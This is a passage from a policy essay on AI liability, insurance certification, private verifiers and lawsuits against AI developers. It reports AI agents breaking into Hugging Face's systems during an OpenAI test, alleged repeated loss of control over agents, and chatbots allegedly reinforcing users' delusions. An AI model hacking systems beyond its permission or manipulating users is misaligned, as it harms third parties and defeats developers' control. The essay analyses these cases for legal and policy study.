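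The weak point is that AIUC has so many roles. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser notes that it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. He compares this to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated, and whose inflated ratings contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. That does distinguish AIUC from a rating agency, but how much depends on how each loss is split between AIUC and its insurance partners.

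Zeltser also points out that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent". He advises buyers to check which agent, tools and model versions the audit covered, because the certificate may not apply to the product they are buying.

The scheme has a bigger gap for the largest developers, because AIUC-1 has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying models. Trout and colleagues also suggest that insurers should, for now, exclude losses caused by failures in those models. The pressure therefore falls on firms that build on the models, such as one selling a customer-service agent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together supply over 80% of the models businesses use in this way, but they come under pressure only if their customers switch to whichever model makes it easier to meet the standard.

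As in the precaution example, the premium gives the vendor no reason to protect strangers who can't sue. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers have good reason to balance the interests of vendors and the public when they help write standards, but they add in a footnote that this depends on how well the liability rules work.

### Speed, expertise, competition and the freedom to leave

The best argument for private standards is probably that they can be updated quickly. Trout and colleagues say that the length of the tasks agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, whereas ISO and NIST take years to revise theirs. If a legislature writes a particular test into law, developers may still be running it long after it has stopped being informative. Kvist told Goldman that top-down regulation is "hard to get right".

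Private standards can also precede law. In 1995, Underwriters Laboratories, a testing body that insurers helped to found in 1894, began studying a device that cuts the power when faulty wiring sparks. It had a standard by late 1996, and the US electrical code required the device from 1999. That was quick, but builders who preferred to save the money installed the device only when a binding code required it.

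The argument from expertise resembles Shavell's point about who knows most about a risk. Model providers and cloud companies already hold records of which safeguards a business has switched on and how often they block a request. Trout and colleagues want insurers to get this information through partnerships, much as car insurers collect driving data. A regulator would usually need legal authority to obtain it. Insurers also have to pay when they misread the data, so they have a reason to learn which tests predict losses. They can learn this fastest for common, moderate losses, such as leaked customer records, but they have no claims to check their tests against for a disaster that has never happened.

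Competition lets companies choose a standard that suits them. NIST's framework is free and flexible but comes with no certificate. STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, concentrates on cybersecurity. AIUC-1 is stricter about testing and more burdensome. The better standards should win if buyers can tell a demanding certificate from a lax one, but otherwise vendors will tend to choose the cheapest. Insurers competing for customers may also be tempted to relax their requirements, which is one reason Trout and colleagues want them to agree on a minimum.

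Dean Ball argues in Hyperdimensional that voluntary standards are valuable because companies can opt out of them. He imagines a startup with a new technique that makes it confident of avoiding most harms. Under a voluntary standard, it could ignore the industry's best practices and still sell its product, whereas a mandatory rule might hold it to an inferior method. This is a good reason not to make every technical detail compulsory, but a reckless company could opt out just as easily. Ball's startup would rely on liability insurance to cover any remaining harm, so his argument still depends on victims being able to sue.

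### Settling liability by contract

Ball would also like contracts to replace many lawsuits. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, published in Hyperdimensional in February 2025, he recounts how American contracts once settled most questions about who paid for harm. In the mid-20th century, judges and scholars such as Roger Traynor and Guido Calabresi extended strict liability to products, even where a contract provided otherwise. They expected manufacturers to compete on safety and insurers to help cover the cost.

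Ball calls the result a failure. Medical malpractice premiums rose 30% a year between the late 1970s and early 1980s, many vaccine makers closed or left the US market, and towns that couldn't get insurance cut public services. These harms are serious, but Ball also says it's impossible to know how many lives strict liability saved. Without some estimate of that, his evidence doesn't justify calling the result a failure.

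In the second part, a week later, he proposes that AI systems negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent, with terms that depend on the risk. A developer might promise a florist generous compensation if the agent malfunctioned, but offer a hospital much less. Lawmakers could set minimum terms, and developers would have to publish basic information about their models. In return for taking part, AI companies would get a shield from tort claims.

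Two businesses have good reasons to settle liability by contract. They know more about the planned use than a court would, and the customer knows in advance what it will receive if something goes wrong. Ball contrasts this with tort litigation, which he likens to a casino because a few plaintiffs win large sums and most get nothing.

Protecting people outside the contract is again the difficulty. Ball suggests that contracts could include compensation for third parties. A reader commenting on Hyperdimensional replied that a bystander has no duty to accept such a deal, and that the terms she would accept depend on what the developer would owe her without one. If the developer would owe her nothing, neither it nor its customer has much reason to pay for her protection.

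Ball answered that contracts can deal with some third-party harms. He accepted that they don't cover catastrophes and might miss some other harms, which he suspects are rare. He also doubted that tort liability makes companies more careful in practice. He agreed that his system would need a statute. Legislators could use that statute to make compensation for strangers a compulsory term. That would help the woman with the empty bank account, but it would be close to tort liability.

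### The White House accord

The most prominent voluntary scheme is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump signed on September 29, 2026, with six technology executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

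The companies agreed to four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out:

- They will monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems.
- An internal team will check that these controls work and see that any problems are fixed.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the controls too.
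- An independent committee of the board will oversee all this and receive the internal and external reports.

The accord lacks most of the parts of AIUC's scheme. It doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, and its four layers don't include a certificate, an insurance price or customers who can take their business elsewhere. A company that broke its word would mainly risk embarrassment. Unlike the experts Ramakrishnan describes, the auditors have no legal right to enter a company that stops cooperating. The board reports might still matter in a lawsuit, since a victim could use an ignored warning as evidence of negligence.

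The signatories promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and the accord allows for turning these into law later. Trump said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety but didn't name any members. In early October 2026 the accord was only days old, too soon to judge it by its audits or by what companies fix as a result.

Trump also comes closest to claiming that private governance is enough. He told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies "understand that they have to self-police", according to ABP Live's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' AI Accord*. Writers who have made the detailed case for markets are more careful. Moreira Tomei and colleagues, as noted earlier, do not claim that private governance is enough. Kvist told Goldman that leaving safety to the AI companies doesn't work because they were already retreating from voluntary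 commitments. Trout and colleagues want governments to backstop insurers for the largest disasters and to require companies to report severe incidents, and they say that insurance cannot replace law enforcement against criminals who misuse AI.

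## The case for licensed private verifiers in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Under the White House accord, each company picks its own auditor, and nobody checks the auditor's quality. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose a stronger arrangement in which governments would license private regulators and AI companies would have to hire one. Dean Ball has turned this into a voluntary scheme, which developers would join because certification would protect them from some lawsuits.

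### A market in regulators

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, first described the idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their scheme, which would cover Anthropic, is meant to solve two problems. Governments struggle to turn broad aims, such as preventing discrimination, into technical requirements, and they can't keep up with changes in AI. Industry standards bodies have the technical skill, but relying on them lets private companies decide how to trade safety against other goals, which Hadfield and Clark think is a job for elected governments.

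They propose that governments choose the results and private regulators find ways to achieve them. A result could be a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or a principle, such as public confidence in road safety. A private regulator gets a license by showing that its methods achieve the result. AI companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but they can choose which one and switch later. The government audits the results and can suspend or revoke the license of a regulator that falls short.

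Private regulators would compete on cost and efficiency but not on safety, because every license would require the same results. A regulator of self-driving cars might use machine learning to search its clients' driving data for behavior that leads to accidents. Hadfield and Clark want investors to pay for tools like this because they doubt government agencies would take the financial risk of inventing them. A regulator could also hold licenses in several countries, so its clients wouldn't have to deal with a separate system in each.

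Hadfield and Clark give an example about biological weapons. The government announces a date by which every developer of frontier models must hire a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks a model to find ways around its safeguards. A group of experts decides which companies get licenses. At first the experts apply a general test of whether a company's work justifies high confidence that terrorists couldn't use the model to help them produce dangerous toxins. They add more specific requirements as they learn what works.

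This is much closer to ordinary regulation than AIUC's certificates. Developers must have a regulator, and governments could authorize the regulators to collect fines, so a careless developer would face penalties even if its customers didn't care about safety.

The scheme may suit frontier AI less well than other industries. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could oversee five or ten private regulators more easily than 1,000 AI companies. But there are so few frontier developers that a government might inspect them directly with about the same effort. Hadfield and Clark also warn that two or three companies may not provide enough business for several competing regulators.

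Weil objects that policing private verifiers takes the same expertise that governments supposedly lack. This problem is less serious when a government can measure the results directly, as it can by counting car crashes without understanding a car's software. For biological attacks, it needs experts who can judge whether the verifiers' tests are any good, because it can't wait for attacks to happen. Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still need technical staff and reliable funding. They cite the Federal Aviation Administration, whose oversight of Boeing was badly underfunded before the 737 MAX crashes.

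### Ball's opt-in scheme

Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he published *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* in April 2025. He credits Hadfield and Clark as a major inspiration, and like them he doubts that a government agency should regulate AI developers directly. He fears that doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups with something to lose from AI would lobby a single regulator to hold the technology back, and that Congress would underfund the regulator. But his scheme differs from theirs in several ways.

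| | Hadfield and Clark | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| Must developers join? | Yes | No |
| Who decides what is safe enough? | The government, by setting outcomes | Each private verifier, by writing a standard |
| What can a developer lose by breaking the rules? | Money, if the government authorizes fines | Its certificate and its protection from lawsuits |

The FRONTIER Act, a 2026 bill in Congress, follows the compulsory model, while California's SB 813 resembles Ball's. His scheme has seven parts:

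1. A legislature creates a commission to license private verifiers. In a federal version, its members would include the heads of science agencies, such as NIST, and people chosen by Congress and the president. The commission judges whether applicants are technically competent and independent of industry, but it has no broad power to write rules for AI.
2. Each verifier publishes a technical standard for safety and security. Ball leaves the content open. The safeguards he has in mind include blocking attempts to get around a model's restrictions, monitoring for illicit requests, and letting the government test models before release.
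3. A developer decides whether to join and which verifier to use. Ball wants oversight to cover the whole company, because individual models can change almost every week.
4. The verifier audits the developer once a year.
5. A certified developer owes no tort damages when other people misuse its models and cause harm. It loses this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, which means much more careless than ordinary negligence requires.
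6. The verifier can withdraw protection from a developer that breaks the standard.
7. The commission audits the verifiers periodically and decides whether to renew their licenses. It can cancel the license of a negligent verifier, such as one that ignores a developer's violations.

When the commission cancels a verifier's license, every developer that verifier certified loses its protection. Ball imagines two companies, A and B, that both choose Verifier C because it is the most lenient. B's poorly checked models then cause a major disaster, and the commission cancels C's license. A loses its protection too, even if it did nothing wrong. This rule gives every developer a reason to avoid a verifier that might approve reckless rivals.

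But the threat may not be very credible. In replies to readers of Hyperdimensional, Ball said that cancelling a license would be "really expensive" for a state, so the harm would have to be "quite bad". A verifier that is only somewhat lax may therefore have little to fear. Cancellation also causes more disruption when a verifier has more clients, so developers could protect a lax verifier by signing up with it in large numbers. B itself may not have to pay for the disaster unless it was at least grossly negligent, because Ball mentions retroactive liability only as an option. Making retroactive liability a standard part of the scheme would strengthen the deterrent considerably.

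### Why Ball distrusts lawsuits over misuse

Ball considers AI a platform technology, one that supports a vast range of other activities. His essay in Hyperdimensional compares it to railroads, telephones, electricity and the internet. In each case, he writes, the United States eliminated or severely limited the provider's tort liability for what customers did with the service. If someone defrauds you by phone, you can't sue the phone company. But an electricity company may have to pay if it fails to maintain a power line and the line starts a fire. Ball would treat AI the same way. He accepts that a developer should pay if its data center explodes, or if a model escapes from one of its own tests and starts scamming people.

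Ball thinks AI developers need protection from lawsuits even more than railroads do. Negligence covers harm that a company could reasonably have foreseen. There are only so many ways to misuse a railroad, but people use intelligence in everything they do, so it is hard to say what harm an AI developer could not have foreseen. He imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence and starts selling it. If the seller were liable for everything that anyone did with it, he would soon go out of business.

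That is a good argument against making developers pay for every misuse, but negligence doesn't require that. The seller would owe damages only if he had failed to take a reasonable precaution, such as turning away an ape who said he was planning a murder. The story is a stronger objection to strict liability, and Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes better account of benefits that a developer can't charge for.

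Ball responds that negligence law works badly in practice. In his example, a struggling company buys an AI sales agent that a startup built on another developer's model. Managers tell the agent to be more aggressive, and it defames competitors. A court might blame the company, the startup, the model's developer or some combination. The competitors will probably sue the developer because it has the most money. Investors who fund lawsuits for a share of the damages can also prolong such cases, and Ball worries that a hostile government could use these lawsuits to harm American AI companies.

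The richest company is sometimes the right one to sue. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility. She adds that companies that host or deploy a model may also deserve a share if their choices contributed to the harm. The managers' instructions in Ball's example clearly contributed to it.

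Ball also doubts that juries can set sensible standards. He imagines a lawyer asking a developer whether it can predict its model's outputs or really understands how the model works, and the developer has to say no. The lawyer then asks whether it knew that AI agents could cause harm, and it has to say yes because it has published a plan for managing those risks. Ball expects jurors to sympathize more with the injured person than with the many people who each benefit a little from AI. The judge's ruling could then affect every developer, though no elected official had approved it. Ball thinks a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months in its competition with China.

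This concern about expertise is reasonable, but Ball's own scheme has a similar democratic weakness, because the verifiers who would write the standards aren't elected either. Ball says lawmakers could set targets, such as a limit on the number of harmful incidents, once they have better data. Until then, the public would have less say than under Hadfield and Clark's version.

A developer that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, can't monitor its users or block dangerous requests, and users can often remove the built-in safeguards cheaply. A victim could therefore always argue that keeping the model private would have been safer. Ball concludes that any liability regime would amount to strict liability for open-weight developers.

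Ball may be exaggerating, since a court weighing precautions should also count what researchers and small companies would lose if the developer kept its model private. But jurors might well overlook those losses. He would let verifiers write separate standards for open-weight models, which would make publication less risky for developers but wouldn't make the models easier to control.

### How far AI resembles a phone network

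Ball concedes that many of the platform industries are "among the most highly regulated in American economic life", and he argues that statutes and regulations deal with their harms better than lawsuits do. That supports replacing some lawsuits with binding rules, but it gives much less support for optional ones. A developer that disliked every verifier's standard could stay out of Ball's scheme and would still face tort liability. Ball describes tort liability as "back up" regulation, but he has just argued that it does this job badly.

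The internet is probably a better precedent for protecting AI developers from lawsuits than the railroads are. Section 230, a federal law, shields websites from liability for what their users post. But a website that hosts a fraudulent message is only passing on someone else's words, whereas an AI model may have written the message.

AI developers can also do more than a phone company to prevent misuse. A phone company would have to listen to its customers' calls to identify fraud, whereas an AI developer can train its model to refuse suspicious requests. Ball lists monitoring and resistance to manipulation among the tasks for which only a frontier developer can take primary responsibility. He also says it would be unjust to leave the police and taxpayers to deal with thousands of AI-assisted frauds a day while the developer did nothing. So he agrees with Weil that developers should bear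 some of the cost of misuse, but disagrees about how to make them do so.

Vaccine makers also have special protection from lawsuits, and Ball praises the federal program that compensates people for vaccine injuries. He cites estimates that victims receive about 85% of the money in that program, compared with roughly half in tort litigation. But his scheme for AI has no compensation fund. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to empty a woman's bank account, she could normally sue only the criminal, whom she might never find. A fund paid for by certified developers would fix this. It would also restore some of the incentive to prevent misuse if each developer's contribution rose with the harm from its models.

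### How much liability would remain

Certified developers could still owe damages for unsafe workplaces and for harm caused by their own use of their models, and they would still have to obey statutes on civil rights, consumer protection and the environment. The exception for a developer's own use has become more important since 2025, when Ball called the idea of a model escaping from a test and scamming people "outlandish". By August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all reported that their models had breached other companies' systems (Scarcella and Merken, 2026, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*). Meta's model did so during cybersecurity testing, which is the kind of case Ball would leave to the courts.

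But the line between misuse and malfunction will often be unclear. In the sales-agent example, the managers asked the agent to be aggressive but didn't ask it to lie. The developer would owe nothing if a court called this misuse, but could face the expensive lawsuit that Ball wants to avoid if the court called it a malfunction. When a reader asked Ball about a certified startup whose financial agent scammed elderly clients, he replied that the outcome would depend partly on whether the startup had deployed the agent itself or sold it to other firms. Such disputes will become more common as agents do more without supervision.

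Ramakrishnan wants courts to let victims take some of these cases to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless, if the model's behavior closely resembled a crime or an intentional tort. Ball's safe harbor could block the same claim if the developer persuaded the court that a user was to blame.

Even in clear cases of misuse, the safe harbor would protect developers that were negligent but not grossly so. Weil argues that a legal shield replaces a broad incentive to reduce risk with a narrow one to do whatever earns the shield. Ball is open to weaker protection, such as a safe harbor that becomes a rebuttable presumption or disappears if misuse causes more than $500m of property damage. With such a threshold, someone would have to estimate the damage before any trial, and some developers might decide the certificate was no longer worth having.

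Suppose the accident in the precaution example would be a clear case of misuse, so the full safe harbor covers all the harm. A strict verifier requires $30m of safety spending and charges a $2m fee. The developer joins the scheme if this $32m is less than it would otherwise expect to pay for safety and damages.

| Damages it expects to pay after an accident | Best safety spending without a certificate | Total expected cost without a certificate | Does it join the strict verifier? |
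|---|---|---|---|
| $500m | $10m | $30m | No |
| $600m | $10m | $34m | Yes, and spends $30m on safety |
| $1bn | $30m | $40m | Yes, and still spends $30m on safety |

The middle case best supports Ball's proposal, because the developer spends more on safety to get the certificate than it would under the threat of a lawsuit. But suppose there is also a lenient verifier that requires only $10m of safety spending and charges the same fee. Joining it costs $12m, so the developer prefers it in all three cases. In the first two, the developer is no more careful than it would have been without a certificate, and its victims lose their right to sue. In the last, its safety spending falls from $30m to $10m, and the chance of an accident rises from 1% to 4%.

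Ball presents developers' choice between certification and ordinary tort liability as a kind of market test of the two systems. But developers would choose the system that cost them less, and the people they might harm would have no say. Developers would also have little reason to accept a demanding standard unless they expected lawsuits to be expensive, so Ball's scheme would work better if uncertified developers faced stronger tort liability.

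## Whether courts can hold AI developers to account in practice

Stronger tort liability makes developers more careful only if the people they harm can win in court. Suppose the developer in the precaution example expects courts to hold it liable for one accident in four. Its expected damages are then $25m if it spends nothing on safety, $10m if it spends $10m, and $2.5m if it spends $30m. Including the safety spending, its total costs are $25m, $20m and $32.5m, so it spends $10m. Spending $30m instead would prevent another $30m of expected harm but save the developer only $7.5m in damages.

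A victim's chance of winning can be this low even if she has a fairly good chance of proving each part of her case. To win a negligence suit, she has to prove duty, breach, causation and damage. If she had a 70% chance of proving each, and the four were independent, she would win only 24% of the time. The developer in the example spends the $30m only once victims win about two cases in three, which would require a slightly more than 90% chance of proving each part.

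### What makes each element hard to prove

A duty of care is fairly easy to establish when a developer's own carelessness injures someone or damages their property. It is harder to establish when a criminal misuses the model. Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that courts now tend to treat misuse by a third party as an "intervening cause", which frees the developer from liability if it couldn't have foreseen the misuse. Developers will struggle to argue that they couldn't foresee misuse, because many have publicly warned about it. But judges have a lot of freedom in deciding what was foreseeable. Some have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, partly because they thought such lawsuits would be bad for society. Courts in different states could therefore disagree about whether the same AI-assisted fraud should reach a jury.

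To prove breach, the victim has to show what a careful developer would have done differently. She can point to a test the developer skipped or a safeguard its rivals used. Negligence law doesn't require her to explain why the model gave a harmful answer, which may be impossible. Her main difficulty is getting the evidence, which is in the developer's files. In an American lawsuit she can demand it through discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant documents, but usually only if her claim survives an early attempt to dismiss it.

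Proving causation depends heavily on what records exist. A chatbot conversation leaves a transcript, so a grieving family can see what the system told their relative. A woman whose bank account was emptied by a criminal with an AI model's help has no such record. Even if she learns which model the criminal used, the developer can argue that a rival's model would have given the same help, so its own carelessness made no difference.

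Several firms may also have contributed to the harm, as in Ball's sales-agent example, and each can blame the others. This is less of an obstacle for a victim who has proved that more than one of them was at fault. In California, she can collect all her economic losses from any one of the firms at fault, though each owes only its own share of the damages for pain and suffering.

The last element, damage, could defeat many claims over AI-assisted fraud. American courts generally don't let people recover financial losses in negligence suits when the defendant hasn't injured them or damaged their property. The California Supreme Court applied this rule in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A leak from a gas storage site had driven thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. The court held that the gas company owed those businesses no duty to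 protect their income, largely because it saw no sensible way to limit such claims once it allowed them.

Courts make exceptions when the two sides have a special relationship, but the woman with the empty account has never dealt with the developer. So she might have no negligence claim even if the developer was careless and her loss was foreseeable. Computer damage is harder to classify. A worm that destroys a machine damages property, but it is less clear that copying a company's data does.

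### Why it matters whether software is a product

Product liability can spare a victim much of the work of proving carelessness. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court held that once a victim shows a product's design caused her injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps the victim a great deal when only the manufacturer understands the design. The victim can also sue other companies that supplied the product or its components.

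Product liability law doesn't apply if software is a service or a form of speech instead of a product, and as of 2024 courts mostly didn't treat stand-alone software as a product. They have also long refused to treat ideas as products, so a publisher isn't strictly liable for a book of bad advice. An AI developer can therefore argue that its model's answers are more like the contents of a book than like a faulty brake.

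Product liability generally excludes purely financial losses too, so it would do little for the fraud victim. It would help most when an AI system contributes to an injury or a death, which is what the best-known lawsuits against AI developers are about.

### What the chatbot cases have decided

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had close ties to the company. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and violation of Florida's law against unfair business practices.

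In May 2025, the federal judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its chatbots expressed. She wasn't prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the US Constitution. She also let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component, the underlying language model. That part of the ruling may matter most to frontier developers, because it suggests that a company can face product liability for a model that another firm builds into its app.

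But the ruling has limited force. Conway was deciding only whether the claims would be legally valid if Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts don't have to follow her. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so neither a jury nor an appeals court will decide what they owed her son. The settlement shows that such a suit can get money out of a developer, but it doesn't establish how careful a developer has to be.

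*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar questions about the maker of a frontier model. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. MLex's *Artificial Intelligence* lists claims for defective design and failure to warn under both strict liability and negligence. If a court decides that ChatGPT isn't a product, the parents could still pursue the negligence claims.

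OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Its main defenses, according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, are that Adam had suicidal thoughts years before he used the chatbot, that other people ignored his requests for help, and that he broke terms of service that prohibit asking for advice about suicide. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act". Neither side's pleadings settle what OpenAI owed him. The case has had some practical effect, since OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18.

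Tech Justice Law (2026), a group representing plaintiffs, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI on October 16. One concerns the suicide of 15-year-old Mathias Habib. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis, according to IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026). The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that by November, at least eight state governments had also brought cases over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults.

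Nearly all of these cases concern people who used the chatbot themselves. The lawsuits over Suzanne Adams's death are a better test of how courts treat harm to third parties. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025, after ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in a California state court, and his estate sued separately in federal court.

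OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss the son's case because it overlapped with the mother's, but he refused on April 13, 2026. As Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* explains, he thought whether the model encouraged harm to others was a different question from whether it encouraged self-harm. The decision was procedural and didn't establish that OpenAI owed Adams a duty.

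Still, Adams's estate avoids one of the defenses in *Raine*, because she wasn't using ChatGPT and so can't have broken its terms of use. OpenAI could instead argue that her son's crime was an unforeseeable intervening cause. A ruling on that argument would clarify developers' duty to strangers much more than *Garcia* did. The court has consolidated the state case with a dozen others, and it could settle before a ruling, as *Garcia* did.

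### The Hugging Face breach

During an internal test in July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI acknowledged the breach, so nobody has to infer whose models were used. The injured party is a business rather than a grieving family, and it wasn't acting as OpenAI's customer when it was harmed. This makes the breach an unusually clean test of liability to third parties.

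Hugging Face would have a strong case on the first three elements of negligence. The attack closely resembles van der Merwe and colleagues' example of a worm escaping from a test, where they thought the developer might well be liable. Hugging Face was one of many companies that a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents could foreseeably hurt. No outsider misused the models, so OpenAI couldn't rely on an intervening cause.

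OpenAI's best argument would be that the incident was unprecedented, and Hugging Face's own chief executive, Clément Delangue, has called it that. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* notes that OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed earlier warning signs. If a jury believed these allegations, it would probably find a breach.

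Damage would be the weak point of a lawsuit by Hugging Face against OpenAI. Hugging Face had to contain the attack and review more than 17,000 actions by the agents, according to Jacobs in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. It could argue that malicious files damaged its servers, but OpenAI could answer that most of the cost was staff time, which is a purely financial loss.

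California's anti-hacking law would solve that problem. It fits Hugging Face's losses better than a negligence claim does, because it lets the owner of a computer recover what it reasonably spent on checking for damage. It also allows three years to sue. But the law covers only "knowing" access, and OpenAI could say that nobody at the company knew what the agents were doing. In that case OpenAI might have been careless without breaking this law, so a negligence claim fits its conduct better. A federal anti-hacking law has a similar difficulty, since it covers intentional access.

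A California law in force since January 1, 2026 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system "autonomously caused the harm", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI therefore couldn't defend itself by blaming the agents. But defendants can still argue about foreseeability, causation and other people's share of the fault, and the law doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in.

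Delangue said in August that Hugging Face didn't want to sue OpenAI and, with about 200 employees, lacked the resources for a long court fight with one of the largest AI developers, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian report on his CNN interview. He asked OpenAI to publish full records of what its agents did and to provide $100m of computing power for research on cyber defense. That might do more good than ordinary damages, but OpenAI could refuse. Hugging Face also had reasons to stay on good terms with other AI companies, as will many businesses harmed by AI.

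The cases that did reach court came from others.

| Claimant | Legal ground | What it could obtain | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Negligence or anti-hacking law | Compensation for damaged systems and, under the anti-hacking law, the cost of checking them | Said in August that it didn't want to sue |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit | Unfair competition, based partly on the anti-hacking law | A court order, but no damages | Sued on September 29 |
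| State of California | Unfair competition and public nuisance | A court order, civil penalties and profits | Sued on November 16 |

LASST wasn't hacked, but it says the incident harmed it by forcing it to divert staff and money. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that this included educating regulators and the public. This harm is indirect, but in 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association rely on diverted staff time when it sued an insurer under the same unfair competition law. LASST also has to show that OpenAI acted "knowingly", which is harder to prove than carelessness. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) explains that LASST alleges OpenAI's employees or officers either knew about the access or were willfully blind to it.

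The group wants the court to forbid OpenAI from accessing other people's computers without permission, including through its agents. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz that he hoped an order would push the whole industry to change how it develops AI. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit". *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) says CNBC reported that the case appeared to be the first public one seeking to hold a developer liable for harm by its rogue systems.

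California's own case doesn't depend on proving a knowing hack or finding a victim willing to sue. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its testing and endangered many people, which would make its conduct a public nuisance. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI answers that California is singling it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab" (quoted in Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). Showing that other labs have the same problem isn't a complete legal defense. In 1932, Judge Learned Hand held that a tugboat company could be negligent for not carrying working radios even though most of its competitors didn't carry them either.

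The penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each of two defendants for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. But courts can also count each misleading statement as a violation. A California appeals court did so in 2022 when it upheld about $302m in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh. The state also wants OpenAI's profits from the alleged misconduct.

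Neither lawsuit would compensate Hugging Face for its losses. The suits could still affect OpenAI's incentives, because a judge might order better monitoring and safeguards. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that discovery could also produce a fuller account of what happened. That could help later victims prove breach, unless OpenAI settles first. Bonta accuses the company of withholding details from his investigators, which OpenAI denies.

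Some plaintiffs want judges to go further and halt AI development. In September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology. On November 12, nonprofits asked a California court to freeze advanced AI development at Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Such an order could prevent harm, whereas damages compensate for it afterwards. But a judge would have to decide in advance which AI research is too dangerous, with less technical support than a regulator would have.

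The RAND panel that Saunders-Medina summarizes also raised the possibility that a hacked company's own customers could sue it for poor security. The company that suffers a breach has traditionally borne the liability, but the panelists thought lawsuits might shift toward developers whose systems made the attack possible. In a case like Hugging Face's, a court could find both the hacked company and the developer at fault. That would reduce what the developer owed, but it would also give the hacked company a reason to sue the developer for a contribution.

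### How European law differs

European Union legislation has settled some questions that American judges are answering case by case. The revised Product Liability Directive covers products released after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI systems used over the internet, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. The directive doesn't treat information as a product, so a European developer could still make the book argument from *Garcia*, that a chatbot's answer is only information.

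The victim doesn't have to prove carelessness. She has to show that the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, and that the defect caused her damage. The directive then helps her with both:

- If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.
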